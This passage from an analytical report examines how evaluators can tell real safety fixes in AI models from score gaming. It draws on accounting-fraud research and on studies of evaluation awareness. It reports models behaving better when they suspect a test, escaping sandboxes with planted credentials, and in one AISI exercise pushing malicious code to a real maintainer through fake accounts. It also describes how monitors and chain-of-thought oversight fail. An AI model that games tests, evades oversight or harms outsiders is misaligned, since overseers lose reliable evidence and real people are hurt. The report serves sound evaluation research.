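The 0.1 cut-off was part of the problem. With two of the three probes, the runs that stayed closest to the original model had small gaps but scored above 0.1, so the screen rejected them. Hochberg therefore tried a separate cut-off for each combination of model and probe on 212 of the runs. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 42% of these runs, 44% of those that passed the first check, and 21% of those that passed both. With these cut-offs, adding the second check roughly halved the rate of large gaps, but the first check alone still didn't reduce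 it. Hochberg chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, so they might work less well on new runs.

The size of the penalty also mattered. Large gaps were less common in runs with higher penalties:

| Penalty | Runs | Gap above 10 points | Gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 76% | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 59% | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 43% | 14% |

This is evidence against the idea that penalties usually just teach a model to hide its cheating. It is compatible with Hochberg's theory, in which a large enough penalty can deter even cheating that the monitor often misses. But it doesn't test that theory, because these penalties applied from the start of training and the theory concerns a penalty that a developer adds after discovering a problem.

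Another setting, which controls how far training lets a model drift from its original behaviour, made a bigger difference among the runs that passed both checks. Of the 40 runs with the loosest settings, 33 had gaps above 10 points, compared with none of the 27 runs with tighter settings.

A small gap can also mean that the code fails every test. Among the runs that passed both checks, the share of answers that passed all the tests ranged from 0.5% to 65%. A developer should therefore look at the gap and the full pass rate together.

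The reanalysis can distinguish a better monitor score from better behaviour, but not deliberate deception from bad programming. Both of its checks use the same probe, so it is not the divergence test described earlier. An evaluator would need the model's weights to run the probes and hidden tests to check the results. The models had only 8 and 12 billion parameters, and all the tasks were short programming problems, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or other kinds of work.

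### What a fix does to harmless requests

The experiments so far mostly test whether bad behaviour has gone. A fix can also do damage, as with the model that refuses the nurse's question about storing vaccines. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 cases in which open models had given practical help with a harmful request. It then tried four methods of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining.

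For each case, they generated 19 variants of the harmful request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. They also generated 10 harmless requests that resembled it in structure or reused its alarming words. A precise fix should make the model refuse the harmful requests and keep answering the harmless ones. The researchers also gave each model MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. These are four of the sixteen combinations they tested:

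| Model and method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.88 points |
| Mistral 7B, AdaSteer | 32.2% → 77.2% | 99.2% → 96.0% | −11.85 points |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.20 points |

If a developer published only how often its model refused harmful requests, all four fixes would look successful. The general test, MMLU, didn't reveal the damage to Llama, whose score hardly moved even though the model stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless requests. Mistral still answered nearly all the harmless requests, but its MMLU score fell by almost 12 points. The Qwen result is the closest to a repair, though its MMLU score also fell by nearly 5 points.

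This is the best of these experiments for separating repair from metric-driven behaviour change. An evaluator can use its method with ordinary access to a model before and after a fix, since the experiment needed the weights only to apply the fixes. The method can't detect test-conditional behaviour, because every request is part of a test. The models in the table have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and developers usually fix large models by training them, so the amount of damage may differ in large models.

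The measurement also depends on an automated classifier that labels each answer as a refusal or not. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators in 92.6% of 202 checked cases. That is accurate enough to detect a fall of 26 points, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between two fixes might be classifier error.

### Attacks on software patches

Software engineers face a related problem when they fix a security flaw, but they can usually check a fix more easily because an attack on a program either works or doesn't. In *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent wrote an attack on a known flaw and another wrote a patch that blocked it. The first agent then attacked the patched program. If it succeeded, the second agent had to improve the patch to block the new attack as well.

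In 41 of 101 runs, a patch that had blocked the original attack failed against a variant. This count may overstate the problem slightly, because the researchers didn't check automatically whether each variant was more than a rewording of an old attack. But the variants did work on the patched programs, so the patches were incomplete.

Later patches weren't obviously safer. The agent found another successful attack in 37% of the runs that reached the second round of attack, 53% of those that reached the third and 50% of those that reached the fourth, although only 8 runs got that far. Human programmers also leave such gaps. The researchers found 14 in official patches. The programs' maintainers later closed all 14, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix.

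To measure the final patches fairly, the researchers wrote a separate set of attacks and hid them from both agents. Patches written in one attempt, without any attacks to test them on, blocked an average of 78.1% of the hidden attacks that the official fix also blocked. Repeated attack and repair raised this to 84.7%, a useful but modest improvement, and increased the average cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09.

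None of this work measured an AI model's behaviour, so 41% is not an estimate of how often safety fixes fail. But the same design would suit a model that refuses one version of a dangerous request. An evaluator would search for variants that still work, let the developer fix them, and then test the model on prompts the developer had never seen. This can distinguish a repair from a fix fitted to known prompts. Such a fix is a form of score adjustment if users still get harmful answers to other wordings. The evaluator would only need to be able to query the model many times, although the software researchers also had the programs' source code.

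### Whether a fix survives more training

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which researchers call unlearning. A model that no longer answers questions about a pathogen may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it and have learned not to use it. A retraining test can help tell these apart.

Suppose a model answers 80% of multiple-choice questions on a dangerous topic correctly before unlearning and 30% afterwards, where guessing would give 25%. An evaluator randomly splits the facts in half, retrains the unlearned model on one half and tests it on the other. If unlearning removed the knowledge, the score on the second half should stay near 30%. If it rises to 75%, the model has recovered 45 of the 50 points it lost without being retrained on those facts, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

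The evaluator should also give the same training to a model that was never trained on the topic. If that model improves as well, the two halves overlap too much, and the rise is weak evidence about unlearning. The test requires the model's weights or the developer's permission to train it.

A fix that fails a retraining test may still stop people from getting the knowledge out by asking the model questions, as long as the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers train the model. The fix would give much less protection if the weights were public, because anyone could do the retraining.

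Even ordinary training can undo a fix. The OpenAI and Apollo researchers took a model they had trained against covert actions and trained it further for performance alone. According to The Decoder, covert actions increased again, and the model referred to the rules less often. In another experiment, they gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor. Safety training suppressed the goal, but it returned under prompts designed to bring it out.

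Developers often keep training a model after testing it, so a regulator can't assume that a result for one version holds for the next. The simplest precaution is to repeat the tests after each substantial update. This would show whether an improvement lasts, but a model that behaves well only in tests could pass every time.

### Planting all four responses

None of these experiments reproduced all four responses in copies of the same model and asked someone else to identify them. Such a test would show how often an evaluator mistakes one response for another, which is what a regulator most needs to know. One team could take an open model that gives harmful help and train some copies broadly for safety, some to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, some on the test questions, and some to behave well only when they see signs of a test. A second team would then try to sort the copies without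 knowing how each was trained.

The experiment would need many copies. If the second team wrongly accused 1 of 10 repaired models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. With 10 wrong accusations among 100 repaired models, the range would narrow to about 5% to 18%. Many research groups can afford to train hundreds of small models, but only a few companies could train that many of the largest ones.

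Planted behaviour may also be easier to recognise than behaviour that arises by accident. Accounting researchers found that models that could detect added accruals did much worse on real frauds. An evaluator who can't sort the planted models shouldn't advise a regulator on fines, and even one who sorts them perfectly could misjudge a commercial model.

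## Comparisons of behaviour in tests and in use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise, or tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. As of late 2026, some leading models suspect tests so often that an improved safety score is hard to interpret without knowing how much their suspicion has also changed.

Suppose a model gives usable help with a biological weapon in 20% of the runs it treats as real use and in none of the runs it treats as tests. In spring, it treats every test run as real use, so the developer measures 20%. By autumn, a new version treats 90% of test runs as tests, so the developer measures 2%. Ordinary users' requests rarely resemble tests, so the new version still helps about 20% of the users who ask for such help.

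A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would avoid if it treated the risk to people as real. Since the error can go in either direction, an evaluator can't apply one standard correction to every score.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Researchers can also search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They also counted "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone oversees or grades the model.

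| What the researchers counted | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model judges the transcript to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning discusses oversight or grading | 62–76% | 0.12% |
| The reasoning says that this is an alignment test | 1.2–27% | 0.018% |

All three measures are far higher in tests than in real use, but they differ so much on the same tests that a developer could truthfully report 99% or 1% for the same model. Ulurmak and Kurban make a similar point when they ask that claims about evaluation awareness state their conditions, denominators and scoring procedures.

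The copy that judged the transcripts mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and some of these came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Written reasoning is also becoming less useful as evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. If a model doesn't write down its suspicions, a count of written suspicions will be too low.

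Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, scores each transcript from an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal activity links awareness of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post mainly criticises the system card for saying very little about whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

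### When recognising a test changes behaviour

Earlier experiments show why it isn't enough to know how often models suspect a test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave models 313 forbidden requests disguised as role-play and added different clues that this was a test. In one version, they told the model in the prompt that it was in a formal evaluation and explained what the evaluation measured. In another, they asked the model to consider its situation and let it see records of five recent evaluations. The table gives the share of safe answers and, in brackets, the share of answers in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test.

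| Model | No clues | Told about the evaluation | Shown past evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% (3%) | 100% (94%) | 93% (55%) |
| Mistral Large | 3% (0%) | 78% (74%) | 92% (97%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1% (6%) | 34% (80%) | 7% (92%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5% (0%) | 5% (0%) | 8% (1%) |

Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 both recognised the test more than 90% of the time when shown past evaluations. Mistral Large then gave safe answers to nearly every request, while DeepSeek R1 still complied with almost all of them. An evaluator could not judge from the recognition rate alone how far to trust either model's score.

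The researchers also showed some models past evaluations while falsely telling them that no evaluation was taking place. The share of safe answers from QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, fell from 58% to 20%. The requests were the same, so the drop probably came from a change in whether the model treated them as a test. But a prompt that describes a safety test also suggests that the operator wants safe answers, so some of the difference may be ordinary obedience. All these models are now old, and current ones recognise tests far more readily.

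### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's recent models show how hard a large improvement can be to interpret. AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened some sandboxes and put something useful outside them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

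*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's sandbox test, Siren, which gives models routine tasks that something outside the sandbox would help them finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that the test has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some prompts stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but none gives permission to leave the sandbox. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, so a filter can't explain the improvement.

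Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable grounds for thinking this is allowed, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Mythos 5 engaged in misaligned use in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. But the newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

That last figure is some evidence of repair, because a model that had recognised the trap would probably not touch the boundary as often as a quarter of the time. But it might recognise the trap only after looking outside and finding a password planted there.

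A comparison between models also points towards repair:

| | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned use in the sandbox test | 12.7% | 0.6–1.6% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Awareness linked to a choice, in Anthropic's audits | 35% | 36% | 43% |

Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, awareness hardly changed, yet misaligned use fell by at least 87%. Something other than awareness, as Anthropic measures it, probably caused most of that fall. Anthropic thinks training models to stay within set limits may have helped, but isn't sure. Three models are too few to settle the question, and the awareness scores come from a different set of tests.

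Awareness of being tested would have its largest effect if Mythos 5.2 used outside resources in 39% of scenarios when it did not suspect a test, the same rate as Mythos 5, and never when it did. Even then, it would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to bring its overall rate down to 3.1%. If the 43% rate of suspicion from Anthropic's audits applied here, awareness alone could only lower the rate to about 22%.

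The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured a much higher rate in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, awareness could lower 39% to under 2%, which would more than explain the improvement.

The two awareness figures measure different things. A model can briefly consider that it might be in a test and carry on as before, which would count towards AISI's 96% but not Anthropic's 43%. The calculation shows that the answer depends on how often suspicion changes what the model does, but it can't establish which explanation is right because neither figure comes from the sandbox scenarios.

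### The AISI incident and its replay

AISI has also studied a more serious kind of misbehaviour. In July 2026, it gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in one run it submitted malicious code to an unrelated, real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

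Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another AI model simulating the outside world's responses so that nobody could be harmed.

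Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 added statements. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. About four statements were enough to produce this answer more than half the time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A safety test that only asked the model for its judgement would have missed the problem.

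This gap between answers and actions differs from test-conditional behaviour because the model answered well and acted badly within the same test. It resembles the result of the earlier training experiment, where safety training improved a model's chats more than its work as an agent.

The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in the runs where it didn't.

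| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

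GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it filled its available memory before the test ended.

Anthropic is unlikely to have achieved the fall from Mythos 5 to the later Claude models by training on these scenarios, because AISI wrote them after the incident. Test-conditional behaviour is harder to rule out. The possibility of an alignment evaluation came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, although the model identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for. The later Claude models were much more aware. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's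 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains it.

The reasons in the table favour training as the explanation, since the later Claude models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. But a model that suspected an alignment test might well write the same thing.

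GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may be higher than the rate at which it would attack real people, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 wrongly called a real person simulated and attacked that person. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where its actions could have had real effects.

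### Which result would separate the explanations

The most useful next experiment would change only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers could run Mythos 5.2 on the same sandbox scenarios twice, once normally and once after removing remarks about tests from its reasoning or damping the internal activity associated with those remarks. If the improvement is a real fix, the model should use outside resources in about 3% of scenarios both times. If the improvement depends on suspicion, the rate in the second run should rise towards 39%.

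A change that large would be obvious after a few dozen runs. Detecting a rise from 3.1% to 6% with 80% power would take about 800 runs in each condition. Damping a model's internal activity can also make it worse at tasks in general, so the researchers would need a control in which they disturb unrelated activity by the same amount.

An easier check, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to tell Mythos 5 that it is in an alignment test and repeat the scenarios. If its rate stayed near 39%, awareness would be a poor explanation for the later improvement, unless the newer model reacts to awareness very differently. If the rate fell to 3%, awareness could explain the improvement but might not be the cause.

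Anthropic could also sort its existing runs by whether the model suspected a test. Suppose Mythos 5.2 ran 1,700 scenarios and suspected a test in 96% of them. It would have used outside resources in about 53 runs and suspected nothing in 68. If the model behaves like Mythos 5 whenever it suspects nothing, about 27 of the 53 cases should be among those 68 runs. If suspicion makes no difference, only about 2 should be. However, the most tempting scenarios may also arouse the most suspicion, in which case the runs without suspicion would look safer than they should. An experiment that varies the model's suspicion is therefore better than sorting runs afterwards.

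Records of real use would be the most direct evidence, and Anthropic has shown that it can search transcripts on a very large scale. The company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet during tests or training. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The scanned transcripts came largely from Anthropic's own tests and training environments, so to compare Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 in use, it would need to apply the same monitor to customers' sessions and allow for differences in the work they gave each model. Real sandboxes also rarely have a password just outside, so even a model with bad inclinations might seldom act on them.

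### Ferrara's definition of a defeat device

The software that let Volkswagen's diesel cars pass laboratory tests is known in emissions law as a defeat device. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, adapts the term to AI models and gives it three conditions. There must be a discriminator, meaning some feature of the input, π, that is more common in tests than in use or the reverse. There must be a concealed swap, meaning that the model behaves differently when the feature is present and neither the model nor its operator has declared this. And the model must score better in tests than in use, so that

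average score in tests − average score in use ≥ Δ > 0

where Δ is the smallest gap that counts. Both averages use the test's stated criterion, such as the share of harmful requests refused.

The definition of a defeat device doesn't require intent, so it applies whether a developer built the mechanism or it emerged during training. It excludes an openly declared safety filter, because nobody conceals it, and a model that simply does worse on unfamiliar questions. It covers a model that has memorised test questions and the special version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on a leaderboard, so it includes some kinds of score adjustment as well as test-conditional behaviour.

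Innocent differences can also meet the conditions. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in English and 80% of those in other languages. If 90% of test prompts but only half of users' prompts are in English, it will refuse about 96% of harmful requests in the test and 89% in use. Language differs between the two settings, the model's behaviour varies with it, and the test score is higher. If the developer hasn't declared this weakness, the model seems to meet all three conditions, even though nothing in it responds to being tested. Ferrara wants to exclude such incidental differences, but the formulas alone don't do so.

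His proposed detection method, Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing, could help with this. An evaluator varies one kind of clue at a time and looks for a change in behaviour concentrated on that clue. Ferrara lists five kinds:

- the wording or format of the prompt, such as multiple choice
- information around the prompt, such as which interface it came through
- hints about who is asking
- resemblance to known test material
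- signs of monitoring or assessment

In the example, the evaluator would send the same requests in the same language with and without signs of a test. The refusal rates would match, showing that those signs did not affect the model's refusals. The evaluator would then vary the language separately and find that the refusal rate depends on it.

Ferrara presents the method as a proposal, and the paper's abstract and introduction mention no results from trying it, so its power and false-positive rate are open questions. Fan and colleagues already varied some of these clues one at a time, which suggests the basic idea is workable. An evaluator who tests all five kinds of clue separately at the 5% level has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, so should use a stricter threshold for each. Ferrara also expects that models may eventually learn to detect the probing.

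### Replaying real conversations before release

Another way to deal with evaluation awareness is to build the test from real use. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can check its forecast from the simulation.

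The researchers studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first used OpenAI's existing test, which covered only disallowed content and consisted of difficult prompts that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. The second assumed that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

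When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time. Across three of the releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Overall, the replay did not beat the assumption of no change, because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of GPT-5.2. But it was the better forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These larger changes matter most for judging whether a new model has improved.

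In the replay, all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real conversations, whereas some were hundreds of times higher in ordinary alignment tests. A low rate of misbehaviour in a replay is therefore much less likely to hold only under testing than the same rate in an ordinary test.

The forecast was worst for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay's software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

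Rare disasters are harder to detect with replay. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including a case. The laws described earlier are mainly about such harms, so replay is no substitute for tests in which evaluators deliberately ask the model for help with weapons. Replay also can't show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked, since nobody asked the old model to use it.

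The main study excluded conversations with attached files, business customers, and developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software. It also didn't cover agents, whose work depends on files and websites that change as they act. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another AI model simulated the results of the agent's commands. When this simulator had access to the original session, the code and records of past commands, a model trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. This result is encouraging, but GPT-6 Astra recognised AISI's simulation as a simulation in most runs, so a simulator that convinces one generation of models may not convince the next.

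Outsiders can't repeat the main study because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally lack access to private conversations, so only the companies that built the models have the best evidence. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data, and correctly indicated the better of two models 64% of the time. An outsider could use WildChat to look for a large change but not to verify a small one.

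The method may be most useful to a regulator because it produces a forecast that someone can later prove wrong. A regulator could require developers to file their predicted rates before release and the actual rates a few months later. But OpenAI chose the conversations, graders and categories for both measurements. A lenient grader would make both rates too low, and they would still agree, so an independent evaluator should regrade a random sample from each measurement.

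### Developer interface and consumer product

Even a test that arouses no suspicion can measure the wrong system. Researchers often send prompts through a developer interface, which connects their software directly to a model, but most people use an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions, web search and filters.

In Anthropic's latest release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. According to Pogorelec, when these safeguards block a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An evaluator who sends Fable 5.2 a list of hacking questions may therefore be grading Opus 4.8 on some of them. Fable 5.2 also blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so a comparison of the two versions would partly reflect how often another model answers in place of each.

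The difference could matter just as much for everyday questions. Suppose an evaluator uses the developer interface to ask a chatbot 200 practical questions about voting, such as when registration closes, and 30% of the answers are wrong or out of date. The developer objects that its website has safeguards the interface lacks.

The objection is reasonable, since a voter who uses the website might get a better answer. To check it, the evaluator asks the website the same 200 questions. If 28% of those answers are wrong, the missing safeguards don't explain the errors. If only 5% are wrong, they probably do, and the first result is weak evidence of what voters see.

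A good score on a developer's consumer app may not apply to a chatbot that another company builds through the developer interface. An evaluator should ask the same questions through both the app and the interface, on the same days because companies update their products without notice, and several times each because answers vary. If the model does well only in the app, the app's added safeguards probably explain the score.

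## Disclosures, incident reports and testimony from inside companies

A test can show that a model's behaviour changed, but not what the developer did to change it. The developer's staff usually know, and they sometimes tell outsiders in surveys, interviews or incident reports, but they choose what to disclose and when.

### What executives admitted

The best-known evidence of this kind in accounting is the 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, in which 80% of executives said they would cut spending to meet an earnings target and 55.3% said they would delay a project. Statistical models of company accounts can only suggest that managers make such cuts in order to meet the target, whereas the survey supports this with executives' own answers.

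The survey doesn't show how often executives cut spending to meet a target. They said what they would do if they were about to fall short, and most companies don't face that choice every year. If 10 companies in 100 are about to fall just short of a target and 80% of their managers would cut spending, 8 companies in 100 will do it. The answers also probably reveal more about legal methods than illegal ones, since an executive can admit to postponing research without admitting to an offence. Cohen and colleagues also quote the survey's acknowledgement that the accounting scandals and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may have changed which methods managers prefer.

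No one seems to have published a comparable survey of AI developers' staff. Such a survey could ask whether they had ever seen a colleague drop a safety test because of its result. To protect respondents, the researchers could ask each to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" after heads and answer truthfully after tails. About half of all respondents would then say yes because of the coin. If 60% said yes in total, the other 10% would come from the half who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 20% of staff had seen it happen. The coin toss makes this estimate less precise, and with 200 respondents the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 34%.

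Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* includes testimony from an individual insider. The article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, and quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Karnofsky explained that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

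This remark is good evidence of an incentive to get low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, but not evidence that anyone acted on it. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. The remark is more credible because it embarrasses the company, but it also helps justify a decision the company had just made.

Gallagher also describes a case at Elon Musk's xAI. The company's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Like a company profit just above zero, a score just inside the limit doesn't show how the developer achieved it.

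### What enforcement records add

Enforcement cases concern things that companies did. In *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) read 2,190 SEC enforcement releases issued between 1982 and 2005 and identified 676 companies that had misstated at least one set of accounts. They used the cases of overstated earnings to build a score that predicts misstatements from warning signs such as high accruals and a workforce that shrinks relative to the company's assets.

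More than half of the companies that misstated their earnings scored 1.4 or higher, compared with 20% of all public companies. If 20 companies in 1,000 misstate their earnings, about 200 of the 1,000 will score 1.4 or higher, including about 10 of the 20. A high score therefore raises the probability of a misstatement from 2% to about 5%, which is enough to decide whose accounts to read first.

Dechow and colleagues expected misstating companies to inflate their credit sales, but they found in the case files that cash sales rose too, partly because many companies had manipulated the transactions themselves, for example by forcing goods onto customers at the end of a quarter. Accruals were already high in the years before the misstatement, either because managers had first used up the discretion that accounting rules allow or because they had expanded too fast and later tried to hide it.

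These records over-represent manipulation that was easy to catch. The SEC has a limited budget and picks cases with strong evidence, often after the company has corrected its accounts, journalists have raised questions or an insider has come forward. Few of the 676 companies are therefore likely to be innocent, but many manipulators are missing from the records. Suppose 50 companies manipulate their earnings crudely and 50 subtly, and the SEC catches 20 of the crude ones and 2 of the subtle ones. A score built on those 22 cases will mostly detect crude manipulation. The other 78 manipulators will be counted as honest in the comparison group, which makes the score worse at telling the two groups apart.

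AI regulators have had too little time to build such a record. For now, outsiders depend on incidents that developers choose to disclose. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that OpenAI published six accounts of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. But according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, the company had held back an incident for weeks while it dealt with a similar one. OpenAI has since started work on a framework for such disclosures.

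Counts of disclosed incidents are a poor way to compare developers because they penalize those that monitor more closely. If one developer monitors all its agents' work and publishes six incidents, while another monitors a tenth and publishes one, the second may well have had more incidents.

### Changes that developers do not announce

Safety frameworks are easier to compare over time than incidents because anyone can set two versions side by side. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every findable public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and recorded whether each was unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added.

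A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change. A change was "partially announced" if the account named the commitment, or its general type, but not what had happened to it. It was "silent" if the account did not mention it even in general terms. This gives two rates:

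strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

These figures come from the eight revisions that developers explained in a changelog or announcement. xAI published no explanation for any of the other four.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
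| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |

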